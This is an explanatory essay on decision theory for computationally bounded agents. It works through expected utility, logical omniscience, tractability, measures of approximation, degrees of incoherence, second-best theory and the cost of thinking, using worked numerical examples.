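# Decision theory for agents that can only solve problems approximately

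## What classical decision theory asks, and why a bounded agent cannot do it

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among options when it is uncertain about their outcomes. In the classical form, Bayesian decision theory, the agent should always hold coherent probabilities for the ways the world might be, update them by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. The statistician L. J. Savage gave the theory its best-known form in 1954, and it is still the usual starting point for work on rational choice under uncertainty.

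Classical decision theory's instruction to choose the best option takes no account of how hard that option is to find. Herbert Simon criticized economists for this in the 1950s and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts, introduced the term "bounded rationality" for an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity agents really have. The term now covers a wide range of work, much of it in psychology. One normative question it covers is what should count as a rational choice for an agent that cannot work out the best one. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, seek a theory for "realistic, bounded agents who can only solve such problems approximately". Others have proposed approximating the Bayesian ideal, weighing the benefits of further thinking against the time and computation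 it uses, looking for the best program a given machine can run, or settling for an option that is good enough.

### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

Take a gamble from the same encyclopedia entry. The agent loses €10 or wins €20, each with probability one half. Weighting each outcome by its probability and adding gives ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the agent values every euro equally, so that utility is simply money, the gamble has an expected utility of 5 against 0 for declining, and the agent should accept. In general, for an option a and possible states of the world s,

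EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s),

where p(s) is the probability of state s and u(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent takes a and the world is in s.

Bayes' rule matters once the agent can learn something. Suppose a coin decides the gamble, with heads for the win, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair or that someone has weighted it to land heads only one time in five. With a fair coin the gamble is worth 5. With the weighted coin it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4. Before any evidence, then, it is worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 4 = 0.5, and the agent should narrowly accept. Now the agent watches a practice toss, which lands tails. To apply Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of tails under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

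P(fair | tails) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.38.

With the new probabilities the gamble is worth about −0.54, and the agent should decline.

The usual justification for maximising an expectation, rather than, say, guarding against the worst outcome, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It assumes that an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, the expected utility axioms. Completeness means that, given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if it ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R. Continuity means that if Q ranks between P and R, some chance mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. An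 agent whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function.

The words "as if" are little help to an agent with little computing power. The theorem is about choices, so the agent could perhaps make the right ones by habit or instinct, without calculation. But any process whose choices agree with expected utility maximisation on every problem of some kind is in effect a procedure for finding the maximising option. Where no feasible procedure exists, no feasible agent makes those choices. The economist Camara calls it "almost tautological" that real choices must be tractable, meaning that a reasonably fast computation could produce them.

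### Logical omniscience

In the coin example, the agent was unsure about a physical fact but sure of the arithmetic. The theory requires this certainty about arithmetic. Under the laws of probability, every logical truth has probability 1, and if a claim A logically implies a claim B, then A cannot be more probable than B. An agent that is certain of some axioms must therefore be certain of every theorem that follows from them, however long the proof.

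This is the assumption of logical omniscience. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka identified it in 1962 in formal logics of knowledge. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the general version, in which agents know all the consequences of what they know, including all tautologies. The assumption is an awkward idealisation in logic, but it causes more serious problems in decision theory because an agent's choices depend directly on its probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some claims are so complicated that even an agent with unlimited computing resources could not work them out unless it was already omniscient.

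### A bet on a digit of pi

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two options. The first pays the value of the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. The second pays 0.6 for certain. The digit follows from the definition of pi, which the agent knows, so a coherent agent assigns probability 1 to the digit's true value. The expected utility of the first option is therefore exactly 0 or exactly 1. The only advice classical decision theory gives is to compute the digit, then take the first option if it is 1 and the second if it is 0.

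Nobody can follow it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it is unknown whether any method can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need 10^82 seconds for 10^100 steps, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

Yet the bet feels easy. The binary digits of pi look like coin tosses to anyone who cannot compute them, so the first option seems to be worth about 0.5, which is less than 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues also think it is rational to take the 0.6 if no feasible computation predicts such digits better than chance.

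Bayesian decision theory rules out that reasoning, because an agent that is certain of the definition of pi cannot coherently assign a probability of 0.5 to "the digit is 1". Letting agents treat every mathematical fact as a coin toss would not solve the problem. The third binary digit of pi after the point is 1, which anyone can work out with a pencil because 0.14159… lies between 1/8 and 1/4. An agent that bet on that digit at even odds would be making a mistake. Whether ignorance of a mathematical fact is excusable therefore depends on what the agent could have computed in the time it had, and the laws of probability do not distinguish excusable ignorance from the other kind.

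The example goes back to Savage, who in a 1967 article on difficulties in the theory of personal probability considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by "making allowances within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox, as he suspected but could not show. The printed article garbled this passage, and the encyclopedia takes it from his draft. Ian Hacking discussed the problem in the same year and thought it entirely general, with pi only a vivid example.

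Savage's bettor could compute the digit but would be foolish to, whereas the bettor in Oesterheld and colleagues' version could not compute it at all. A theory that weighed the effort of computing against the prize would handle Savage's case, but an agent facing the 10^100-th digit would still need to know what to do after sensibly deciding not to try.

I. J. Good suggested in 1983 that the agent imagine an accomplice who knows the 10^100-th digit of pi but won't reveal it. The agent can then be coherently unsure what the accomplice knows. According to the encyclopedia, this replaces uncertainty about a necessary truth with uncertainty about a guessing game involving that truth. It also does not solve the boundary problem, since one could imagine the same kind of accomplice for the third digit. Bruno de Finetti's approach restricts the possible states of affairs to those that some finite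 procedure can verify. This does not help with the bet on pi either, because a finite procedure does settle the 10^100-th digit but is far too long to carry out.

A defender of the classical theory can say that it is a standard for judging choices, not a procedure for making them. The encyclopedia compares it to Peano's axioms, which define a correct sum for children and adults alike, though no one would teach a child to add by handing over the axioms. On this view, the bounded agent needs better teaching, and the standard can stay as it is. But if the digit in the bet on pi is 1, then by this standard the person who took the 0.6 chose wrongly and the one who bet on the digit on a hunch chose correctly. If the digit is 0, even someone who preferred a certain 0.1 to the bet chose correctly. A standard that can count a hunch as correct and a careful choice as wrong is of little use for telling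 good bounded reasoning from bad, which is what we wanted it for.

### Tractable and intractable choices

The bet on pi offers only two options, but the agent cannot work out a fact it needs to choose between them. Planning problems tend to be hard because there are far too many options to compare, even though every relevant fact is known. The standard example, which Oesterheld and colleagues also use, is the travelling salesman problem. A salesperson has a list of cities and the distance between each pair, and wants the shortest round trip that visits them all. Finding the length of any one tour takes only addition. But if distances are the same in both directions, n cities allow (n − 1)!/2 different tours, which makes 12 for five cities, 181,440 for ten and about 6 × 10^16 for twenty. Under classical decision theory, the salesperson should take the shortest tour, and the known distances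 logically determine which tour that is.

An agent that is unsure about 300 yes-or-no facts must sum over 2^300 possible states, about 2 × 10^90, unless the problem has structure that allows a shortcut. This is why Oesterheld and colleagues say that Bayesian updating is feasible only in small or highly structured environments.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable, or feasible to solve, if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. This means that, for some constants C and k, the algorithm never takes more than C × n^k steps when the problem's description has length n. Doubling the length of the description multiplies this bound by 2^k, whereas going from ten cities to twenty multiplied the number of tours by more than 300 billion. The bound depends on the length of the description, not the size of the numbers in it. Writing 10^100 takes only 333 binary digits, so a method that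 needs 10^100 steps to find that digit of pi is hopelessly slow by this measure too.

A solution can be hard to find even when it is easy to check. Scientific American gives the example of an author who cannot find flights for a book tour that stay within budget. When the author's agent sends an itinerary, it takes a minute to confirm that it reaches every city and to add up the fares. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the class P contains those that one can also solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would prove that P = NP, as Maths Careers explains.

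Claims that some choice is intractable usually carry a condition such as "if P and NP differ", because whether the two classes differ was still an open question in late November 2026. Most researchers expect them to differ, Maier (2026) writes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, mentions announced solutions to two others, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, but none to this one.

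Intractability results have other qualifications, which Liu (2026) explains in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, a study of how hard it is to act well on evidence. Intractability is defined by the worst case, so no fast algorithm handles every instance of an intractable problem, though many instances may be easy. The definition also concerns how running time grows with the size of the input. A polynomial-time algorithm with a huge constant can therefore be useless in practice, and an exponential one can work well on small inputs. Liu treats polynomial time as a lenient test of whether a method scales. A way of choosing that fails even this test should not be prescribed for agents in general.

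### Measuring an approximation

An agent that cannot reach the best option has to accept a worse one, and comparing methods for choosing it requires a measure of how much worse it is. The simplest measure is additive error. A method has additive error at most ε if the expected utility of its choice is never more than ε below the best available. Another measure is the approximation ratio, which is the fraction of the best achievable expected payoff that a method guarantees on every problem in a class. With a ratio of 0.8, the agent's expected payoff is always at least 80% of the best achievable.

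Some methods use random numbers, for instance to simulate possible evidence, and an unlucky sample can produce a bad result. Such methods can have "probably approximately correct" guarantees, a notion from machine learning theory. Liu's version guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method chooses a policy whose expected payoff, averaged over the evidence that might come in, is at least a fraction c of the best expected payoff. If c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the chosen policy achieves at least 90% of the best expected payoff in at least 95% of runs. Since payoffs in Liu's model are all positive, the average over all runs is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the best. The 5% covers only bad luck in the method's own random draws, because the expected payoff already accounts for chance in the world.

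The ratio has a flaw that matters more in decision theory than in computer science. Suppose the best option has an expected utility of 10 and the agent finds one worth 8, which gives a ratio of 80%. Adding 100 to every utility changes no preference, since every option's expected utility rises by the same amount. But the best option is now worth 110 and the agent's choice 108, so the ratio rises to 98% even though the agent has made the same choice from the same options.

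The first set of numbers is not uniquely correct, because the expected utility axioms determine a utility function only "up to a positive affine transformation", as *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) and most of the literature put it. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by a positive number, leaves the represented preferences unchanged. The zero point and the unit are therefore conventions, as they are on a thermometer. The arbitrary unit is a problem for additive error, since multiplying every utility by ten turns an error of 2 into an error of 20.

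Computer scientists mostly work with quantities that have a natural zero, such as money or distance, but the problem arises even there. *Differential approximation* (Ausiello and Paschos, 2005) discusses two problems about networks of points and links. One is to pick as few points as possible so that every link touches at least one of them (a vertex cover). The other is to pick as many points as possible with no link between any two (an independent set). The points left out of a vertex cover always form an independent set, so solving one problem solves the other. In a network of 100 points whose smallest cover has 50, a cover of 98 is within a factor of two of the best, which counts as a respectable guarantee. But the same choice leaves an independent set of 2 points, which is 4% of the best possible size.

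A ratio guarantee may not even rule out the worst solution. If the worst solution to a minimization problem has at most twice the objective value of the best, a method guaranteed to come within a factor of two may return the worst solution every time. Hassin and Khuller make this complaint in *z-Approximations* (2001).

Ausiello and Paschos report a proof that no formula using only the achieved value and the best value can avoid this problem. Shifting and rescaling can turn any pair of values in which the first is smaller, such as 8 and 10, into any other such pair, such as 0 and 1, so a measure that ignored shifts and rescalings would have to give every imperfect choice the same grade. They describe a measure that also uses the value of the worst option and calculates how far along the range from worst to best the choice falls. If the worst option in the example is worth 5, the three measures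 behave as follows.

| Measure | Worst 5, chosen 8, best 10 | After adding 100 | After multiplying by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive error | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Approximation ratio | 80% | 98% | 80% |
| Position between worst and best | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Hassin and Khuller use a measure of this kind for the travelling salesman problem. They give a polynomial-time method whose tour exceeds the shortest by at most a third of the gap between the shortest and longest tours. But such a measure depends on options that no one would ever take. If an option worth −90 is added to the example, the same choice of 8 lies 98% of the way from worst to best. The worst option can also be as hard to find as the best, as it is for the travelling salesman. A theory of approximate choice can stipulate a zero, as Liu does in assuming that all utilities are positive, or it can take the worst option as a reference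 point. In both cases it relies on something that the agent's preferences among the serious options do not determine.

### Five requirements

Oesterheld and colleagues warn against hoping for too much here. No theory, they hold, could tell an agent how best to spend ten hours of computing time on any problem whatever, or at what odds to bet on an unproved conjecture. Short of that, there are five things it seems fair to require of a theory of choice for bounded agents:

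1. The agent can carry the theory out with the time and computing power it has.
2. The theory recommends something when the best option is out of reach, as it is in the bet on pi.
3. It specifies what makes one approximation better than another, and the verdict does not depend on where someone happened to put the zero of utility.
4. It does not need a prior optimisation over methods of deciding, which would be a further decision problem and often a harder one.
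5. It stays consistent when the world contains or predicts the agent, for example when an option pays only if the agent is going to turn it down.

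## Keeping the Bayesian ideal and approximating it

Many philosophers and economists would keep the classical theory as the standard for right choice and ask bounded agents to come as close to it as they can. This works only if getting closer to the ideal is always an improvement and the agent can tell which changes bring it closer.

### The ideal as a standard

In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Jessica Hullman (2025) argues for keeping the Bayesian ideal on practical grounds. The expected utility of an ideal Bayesian agent is an upper bound on what any decision-maker can achieve with the same information, so researchers can use it as a benchmark for real decisions. Hullman argues that critics who object that people are not rational have mistaken this benchmark for a description of how people decide.

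The gamble on a possibly weighted coin shows how the benchmark works. An ideal agent that sees the practice toss accepts the gamble after heads and declines it after tails. Heads has a probability of 0.35 and raises the gamble's expected value to about 2.43, so this policy earns 0.35 × 2.43 ≈ 0.85 on average. An agent that ignores the toss and always accepts earns 0.5 on average. It therefore loses 0.35 by ignoring the toss, which is also the most anyone should pay to see it. An agent that has never heard of Bayes' rule and follows the ideal agent's policy without calculating anything also earns 0.85, so its choices are perfect by the classical standard.

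This is useful, and the five requirements for a bounded theory do not replace it. But the classical theory classifies an agent's probabilities only as coherent or incoherent. Almost every real agent would count as incoherent, and an agent that cannot be fully coherent would have no reason to become a little less incoherent.

### Degrees of incoherence

Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, tries to supply that reason. Some goods are winner-take-all. The runner-up for a dream job gets nothing (an example from the book that Jackson cites in *Settling the Unsettled*), whereas someone learning a language benefits from every bit of progress. Staffel argues that becoming more rational is like learning a language, because less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and guide action better.

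To support this, Staffel looks for a benefit of coherence, finds a way to measure how much of the benefit an agent has, and then picks a distance measure on which agents gain more of it as they get closer to coherence. Jackson lists four candidate measures, including ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.2 and no rain a probability of 0.2 as well. Coherent probabilities would be r and 1 − r for some r, and the squared Euclidean distance to such a pair is

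(0.2 − r)² + (0.2 − (1 − r))².

This is smallest at r = 0.5, where it equals 0.18. The nearest coherent agent thinks rain and no rain equally likely.

Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* works out what happens as an agent that gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.2 each moves both numbers straight towards 0.5. The move makes the agent more accurate. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what does not) and adding up the squares. The agent starts with a score of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 whether or not it rains. The move also gives protection against a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent considers fair one by one but that together guarantee a loss. At its original probabilities, the agent would sell one ticket for €0.20 that pays €1 if it rains, and another for €0.20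 that pays €1 if it doesn't. It would take in €0.40 and have to pay out €1.

| Probability of rain and of no rain | Squared distance from coherence | Brier score | Sure loss on the two bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 each | 0.18 | 0.68 | €0.60 |
| 0.3 each | 0.08 | 0.58 | €0.40 |
| 0.4 each | 0.02 | 0.52 | €0.20 |
| 0.5 each | 0 | 0.50 | €0 |

Each step increases accuracy and reduces the sure loss, so the agent benefits even if it never reaches full coherence. This result depends on how the agent moves toward coherence, though. Probabilities of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain are coherent, but if the day stays dry their Brier score is 1.62, far worse than the 0.68 the agent started with.

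Even the direct route can lead to worse decisions. Konek's example uses a coin of known bias, but the same numbers can be applied to the weather. Suppose a trader has these incoherent probabilities and also knows that the chance of rain is 0.2. A covered market pitch earns 3 in rain and 4 in dry weather, while an open pitch loses 1 in rain and earns 6 in dry weather. Given the true chance of rain, the expected value is 3.8 for the covered pitch and 4.6 for the open one. A trader who acts on the 0.2 probability of rain correctly chooses the open pitch. After moving to 0.5 and 0.5, the trader values the covered pitch at 3.5 and the open one at 2.5, so takes the covered pitch and gives up 0.8 in expected value.

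The trader should have left the probability of rain at 0.2 and raised the probability of no rain to 0.8. But a trader who had been acting on the 0.2 for no rain would have chosen the covered pitch from the start. Konek allows for this by scoring separately how well each probability guides the choice, then adding the scores. The total is 8.4 at the start, 7.6 when both probabilities are 0.5, and 9.2 when rain has probability 0.2 and no rain has 0.8.

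Staffel recommends the direct route to coherence only to a thinker with nothing else to go on, and says the theory is meant to evaluate thinkers, not to guide how they change their minds. Jackson finds this a little disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers. As a repair, Konek proposes measuring the practical value of probabilities by how well they guide choices in general, instead of by sure loss. If that measure and the measure of accuracy are similar enough, some route to coherence always improves both. So Staffel's central claim probably survives as the claim that some ways of becoming more coherent are sure to help, though it is much less clear how an agent would find them.

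### Nearly obeying the axioms

Staffel's argument is about probabilities. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, prove a comparable result about preferences. They consider lotteries over a finite list of prizes and make four assumptions:

1. The agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous.
2. Some single prize for certain is at least as good as every lottery, and some single prize for certain is at least as bad.
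3. Among mixtures of the best and worst prizes, the agent strictly prefers a higher chance of the best.
4. The agent reduces compound lotteries correctly to within ε.

Only the fourth condition is relaxed from its usual form. For each lottery p, there is a mixture of the best and worst prizes that the agent finds exactly as good as p. Let u(p) be the chance of the best prize in that mixture. Expected utility theory requires a mixture of lotteries p and q, with weight λ on p, to have the value λu(p) + (1 − λ)u(q). Condition 4 lets the mixture's value differ from this by less than ε.

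Under these assumptions there is an expected utility function ℓ, also running from 0 to 1, that agrees with u on every single prize. For any lottery p that gives k ≥ 2 prizes a positive probability,

|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (k − 1)ε.

The bound is tighter for lotteries with few prizes because the proof builds each lottery by mixing in its prizes one at a time, and each step adds an error of less than ε. A lottery with two prizes takes one step and a lottery with ten takes nine, so if ε is 0.02, u and ℓ differ by less than 0.02 on the first and by less than 0.18 on the second. An agent that chooses between two-prize lotteries by maximising ℓ therefore loses less than 0.04 as measured by its own valuation u, on a scale where the best prize is 1 and the worst is 0.

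A partial converse also holds. If u and ℓ are everywhere within ε of each other, the agent reduces compound lotteries to within 4ε.

Chambers and Echenique prove a weaker result for the more famous independence axiom. Suppose an agent is indifferent between p and q, and mixes each with the same third lottery. Their relaxed axiom requires that some change of less than ε to one of the mixing weights restores indifference. The bound for n prizes is then n²ε. With ten prizes and ε = 0.02, the bound is 2, which does not constrain functions that run from 0 to 1.

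How large is ε for real people? In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 80% of respondents preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Independence rules out this combination, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Chambers and Echenique take a standard psychological model that reproduces the pattern and find that raising the 25% to 27% removes the conflict. The violation looks small for these four lotteries, but across all chances of winning a single prize, the model's valuations differ from expected utility by as much as 0.1.

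A more basic limit for a bounded agent is that the theorem requires completeness and transitivity to hold exactly, over every lottery. The scale also depends on the worst prize, as in the measure that Ausiello and Paschos describe, so adding one very bad prize could make 0.04 larger than every difference the agent cares about.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. Chambers and Echenique have similar results for agents that do not, but these do not cover an agent that considers a range of probabilities and values each option by the worst of them. If such an agent puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.7, it values a bet paying €10 on rain at €3, and a bet paying €10 on no rain at €3 too. Half of each bet together pays €5 whether or not it rains, which is €2 more than the average value of the two bets. At ten times the stakes, the gap is €20. Because the gap grows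 in proportion to the stakes, the theorem does not provide an expected utility function that stays within a fixed distance of this agent's valuations.

### Copying part of the best policy

Abram Demski, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, doubts that "approximate the ideal" is usable advice. An agent that cannot compute the ideal choice cannot compute its distance from that choice either. If it discovers part of what an ideal agent would do, copying that part may leave it worse off than copying nothing.

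Suppose the best policy is to buy a risky investment together with a hedge that pays out when the investment fails. Buying both earns 10, buying nothing earns 0, and buying the investment alone loses 20. A bounded agent works out that the best policy includes the investment, but finding the right hedge is too hard for it. Buying the investment alone matches the best policy on one of the two purchases, while buying nothing matches it on neither. If the agent measures its distance from the ideal by counting matches and minimises that distance, it buys the investment alone and loses 20 instead of buying nothing and earning 0.

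The outcome is less extreme if the agent can find part of the hedge. If losses shrink in proportion to the fraction h that it finds, investing earns 30h − 20. The agent earns 7 with nine tenths of the hedge, so imitating the ideal policy works well, but it loses 5 with half. Below two thirds, investing loses money, and the agent does better to abandon the ideal policy entirely.

Staffel's earlier paper *Should I pretend I'm perfect?* (2017) finds that the same problem can arise with beliefs, because an agent with imperfect beliefs does not always get the best results by forming new ones the way an ideal agent would.

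In some cases there may be no ideal agent to imitate. Daoust points out in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* that a fair comparison requires the ideal agent to have the same knowledge as the real one. But someone who has just failed a test of probabilistic reasoning knows that they reason imperfectly, and may sensibly respond by deferring to experts. An ideal agent cannot know this about itself, because it reasons perfectly. Daoust considers limiting the comparison to requirements that don't depend on evidence, such as coherence, but this leaves out most of what Bayesians ask for.

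The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo would keep the primary norms of the ideal and add secondary norms for compensating for one's failings. Wolfgang Schwarz likes the distinction but notes that it won't persuade someone who thinks we should simply accept the risk of error.

### The theory of the second best

Economists met a version of this problem decades earlier. In *The General Theory of Second Best*, first published in 1956, Lipsey and Lancaster studied what happens when something blocks one of the conditions for an optimum. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, sets out the mathematics. An agent maximises F(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to a constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. Writing Fᵢ and Gᵢ for the rates at which F and G change with xᵢ, the best point satisfies

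Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ for i = 1, …, n − 1.

Suppose a further constraint makes one of these equations impossible to satisfy. The best remaining point may then violate the others too, so in general the agent should not insist on satisfying them.

Daoust applies this to Staffel's framework. Anna knows that A and B are independent and that the chance of both is 0.5. Her probabilities for A, B and not-B are a, b and c, so she should have ab = 0.5 and b + c = 1. Daoust measures her distance from these requirements as (ab − 0.5)² + (b + c − 1)² and restricts which combinations of probabilities she can hold. The smallest distance she can then reach is about 0.0198, where b + c is roughly 0.94. The only requirement she can still meet exactly is b + c = 1, but meeting it would increase her total distance to about 0.024.

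Philosophers have often read too much into the theorem. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, stress that it shows only that one cannot assume the second-best option is like the best, not that the two must differ in every respect. The theorem also applies only to smoothly varying quantities, so it does not strictly cover a yes-or-no choice like buying the investment. Nor does it hold when each variable contributes to the total separately.

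That last exception matters most for bounded agents. In one of Hammerton and Patra's examples, a doctor prescribes a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes. If the pharmacy has run out of one, the patient should still use the other. In another example, pill A treats a heart condition and pill B controls pill A's debilitating side effects, so taking only one may be a bad idea. The investment and its hedge are like the two pills. Sudden jumps in value also cause problems. If a government adds $1,000 to a pension only when the saver puts in at least $1,000, a saver who puts in $900 is close to the ideal contribution but gets none of the government's money.

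### Measuring the shortfall in value

A defender of the ideal has a good reply to the investment case. Closeness to the best policy should be measured in expected utility, not resemblance. Buying the investment alone falls 30 short of the best policy, and buying nothing falls only 10 short, so buying nothing is the better approximation. Under classical decision theory, an agent without the hedge should compare −20 for buying the investment with 0 for buying nothing, and need not copy the parts of the optimal policy it happens to know.

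I think this answers the objection to partial imitation, at least where the agent knows what its own options are worth. It doesn't answer Demski's other point, that the agent cannot compute its distance from an optimum it cannot find. But an agent can sometimes put an upper limit on that distance. In the travelling salesman problem, the shortest set of links that connects all the cities is easy to find. It is never longer than the shortest tour, because removing one leg from a tour leaves all the cities connected. If the shortest set of links is 100 km long, a 120 km tour is at most 20% longer than the shortest tour.

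Limits like this are not always available, and for some problems even approximating the optimum is intractable. In the bet on pi, the agent knows that no option pays more than 1, so taking the 0.6 falls short of the best option by at most 0.4. It cannot feasibly compute a tighter limit.

### Telling good approximations from bad

The ideal therefore lacks an account of which steps towards it are improvements. As a starting point, Hammerton and Patra's examples suggest that an agent can adopt whichever good parts of a policy it finds when the parts contribute separately, but needs to check what a part is worth without the rest when they interact.

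Such an account would also have to cover what an agent should do when it notices an inconsistency in its beliefs or preferences. The laws of probability rule out assigning 0.2 to rain and 0.2 to no rain, but they do not determine which number to change. In the trader's case, the known chance of rain settled it. An agent that prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P has the same difficulty, because the expected utility axioms require it to change at least one of these preferences but do not determine which.

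The usual Bayesian rule for learning from evidence is undefined for an agent whose starting probabilities are incoherent. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) extend a standard argument for the rule, based on avoiding sure losses over time. The result is a target for updating plans that applies to both coherent and incoherent agents.

Demski would go further and look for standards that bounded agents can fully meet. Computer scientists already use such standards. They call a sorting method optimal if no other method needs substantially fewer steps as lists get longer, and several common methods meet this standard. A good theory of approximation might even make the original ideal less important. Logical induction grew out of attempts to approximate an ideal assignment of probabilities to mathematical claims, but it is now interesting mostly for how the beliefs behave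 while they are still being refined.

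## Counting the cost of thinking

Savage asked in 1967 whether the classical theory could allow for the cost of thinking. I. J. Good, who later imagined the accomplice with the digit of pi, thought it could. He proposed maximising expected utility after deducting the cost of thinking, which he called "type II rationality". Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace the idea to a 1952 article by Good. Good had also reached the problem about pi before Savage did. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, cites a passage Good wrote in 1950 about a bet on the millionth digit.

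On this view a bounded agent still maximises, but it maximises a different sum. Icard writes it as

V(π) = U(π) − C(π),

where π is a program, meaning any procedure that leads from what the agent perceives to what it does. U(π) is how well the program does at the task on average, and C(π) is what it costs to run. An agent that stops thinking early may be doing exactly what it should.

### The value of a computation

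Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth either 8 or 14. The agent could work out B's value from what it already knows, but that takes effort, and until then the two values seem equally likely. If the agent acts now, it takes B and expects 11. If it works out B's value first, it takes A when B is worth 8 and B when B is worth 14, so it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 14 = 12, before subtracting the effort. Thinking improves the decision by 1 on average, so it is worthwhile if the effort subtracts less than 1. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from one more step of thinking, minus the amount subtracted for that step's effort. If that amount is 0.3, the value of computation here is 0.7.

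The improvement comes entirely from cases where the agent changes its choice. If A were worth 7, the agent would take B whatever it found out, so thinking would gain it nothing. A problem's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether to keep working on it. As *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out, an unsolved problem may still offer a useful next step, or the agent may have run out of steps it expects to help.

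### Estimating the value

The sum was easy because the agent knew the possible results of the calculation and what it would do after each one. A chess player deciding whether to examine a line of play has to guess what they might find and what further analysis that might prompt, and guessing well also takes thought.

Deciding how best to use thinking time can be as hard as the problems the agent is thinking about. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* considers an agent with several problems to solve and algorithms whose answers improve the longer they run. Finding the best way to divide the available time among the problems is NP-complete. For some planning problems, an agent can find the best amount of planning in polynomial time, but *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) still calls the exact method "utterly impractical". Time spent finding that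 amount is no longer available for planning, and deciding how to split time between the two also takes time, which starts a regress.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, simplify the task of estimating the value of each step of thinking by assuming that the agent must act immediately afterwards. Their program for the board game Othello used this estimate to choose which positions to examine next. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for such games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions, so the advantage came from better choices of which positions to examine.

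Russell and Wefald also show that the shortcut is "untenable in general". One reason is that some steps are useful only in combination. Suppose B is worth 14 if two unknown digits are both odd or both even, and 8 otherwise, and working out each digit lowers the agent's score by 0.3. Knowing only one digit doesn't change the odds that B is worth 14, so the shortcut gives working it out a value of −0.3, and the agent takes B for an expected 11. If it worked out both digits, it could take B when B is worth 14 and the other option, worth 10, when B is worth 8, for an expected 12 − 0.6 = 11.4. The agent could look two or more steps ahead, but the number of plans to compare grows very quickly with the number of steps.

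### Choosing a Turing machine

Halpern and colleagues put the choice of how to think into the decision problem itself. Their agent chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and the machine reads an input and outputs an action. Each machine M also has a complexity on each input, such as its running time or the memory it uses. The agent picks the machine with the highest value of

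Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, output of M, complexity of M),

where s is the state of the world and t is the input.

In the main example, someone asks an agent with no computer whether a given number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. If thinking were free, the agent should answer whenever it had more than a 50.05% chance of being right.

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, note that the best machine depends on how the number is chosen. Only about 3.7% of the numbers below 2^40 are prime, so if someone draws one of them at random, a machine that answers "not prime" without testing it wins about $925 on average. Suppose instead that prime and non-prime are equally likely, that a complete test costs the agent $300 worth of effort, and that a quick test, which is right nine times in ten, costs $50.

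| Machine | Expected winnings | Cost of running it | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Guess | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Quick test | $800 | $50 | $750 |
| Complete test | $1,000 | $300 | $700 |

The quick test is best, even though the agent knows that the complete test never fails. If $10,000 were at stake, the complete test would be better, since it would be worth $9,700 compared with $7,950 for the quick test. With only $50 at stake, the agent should decline.

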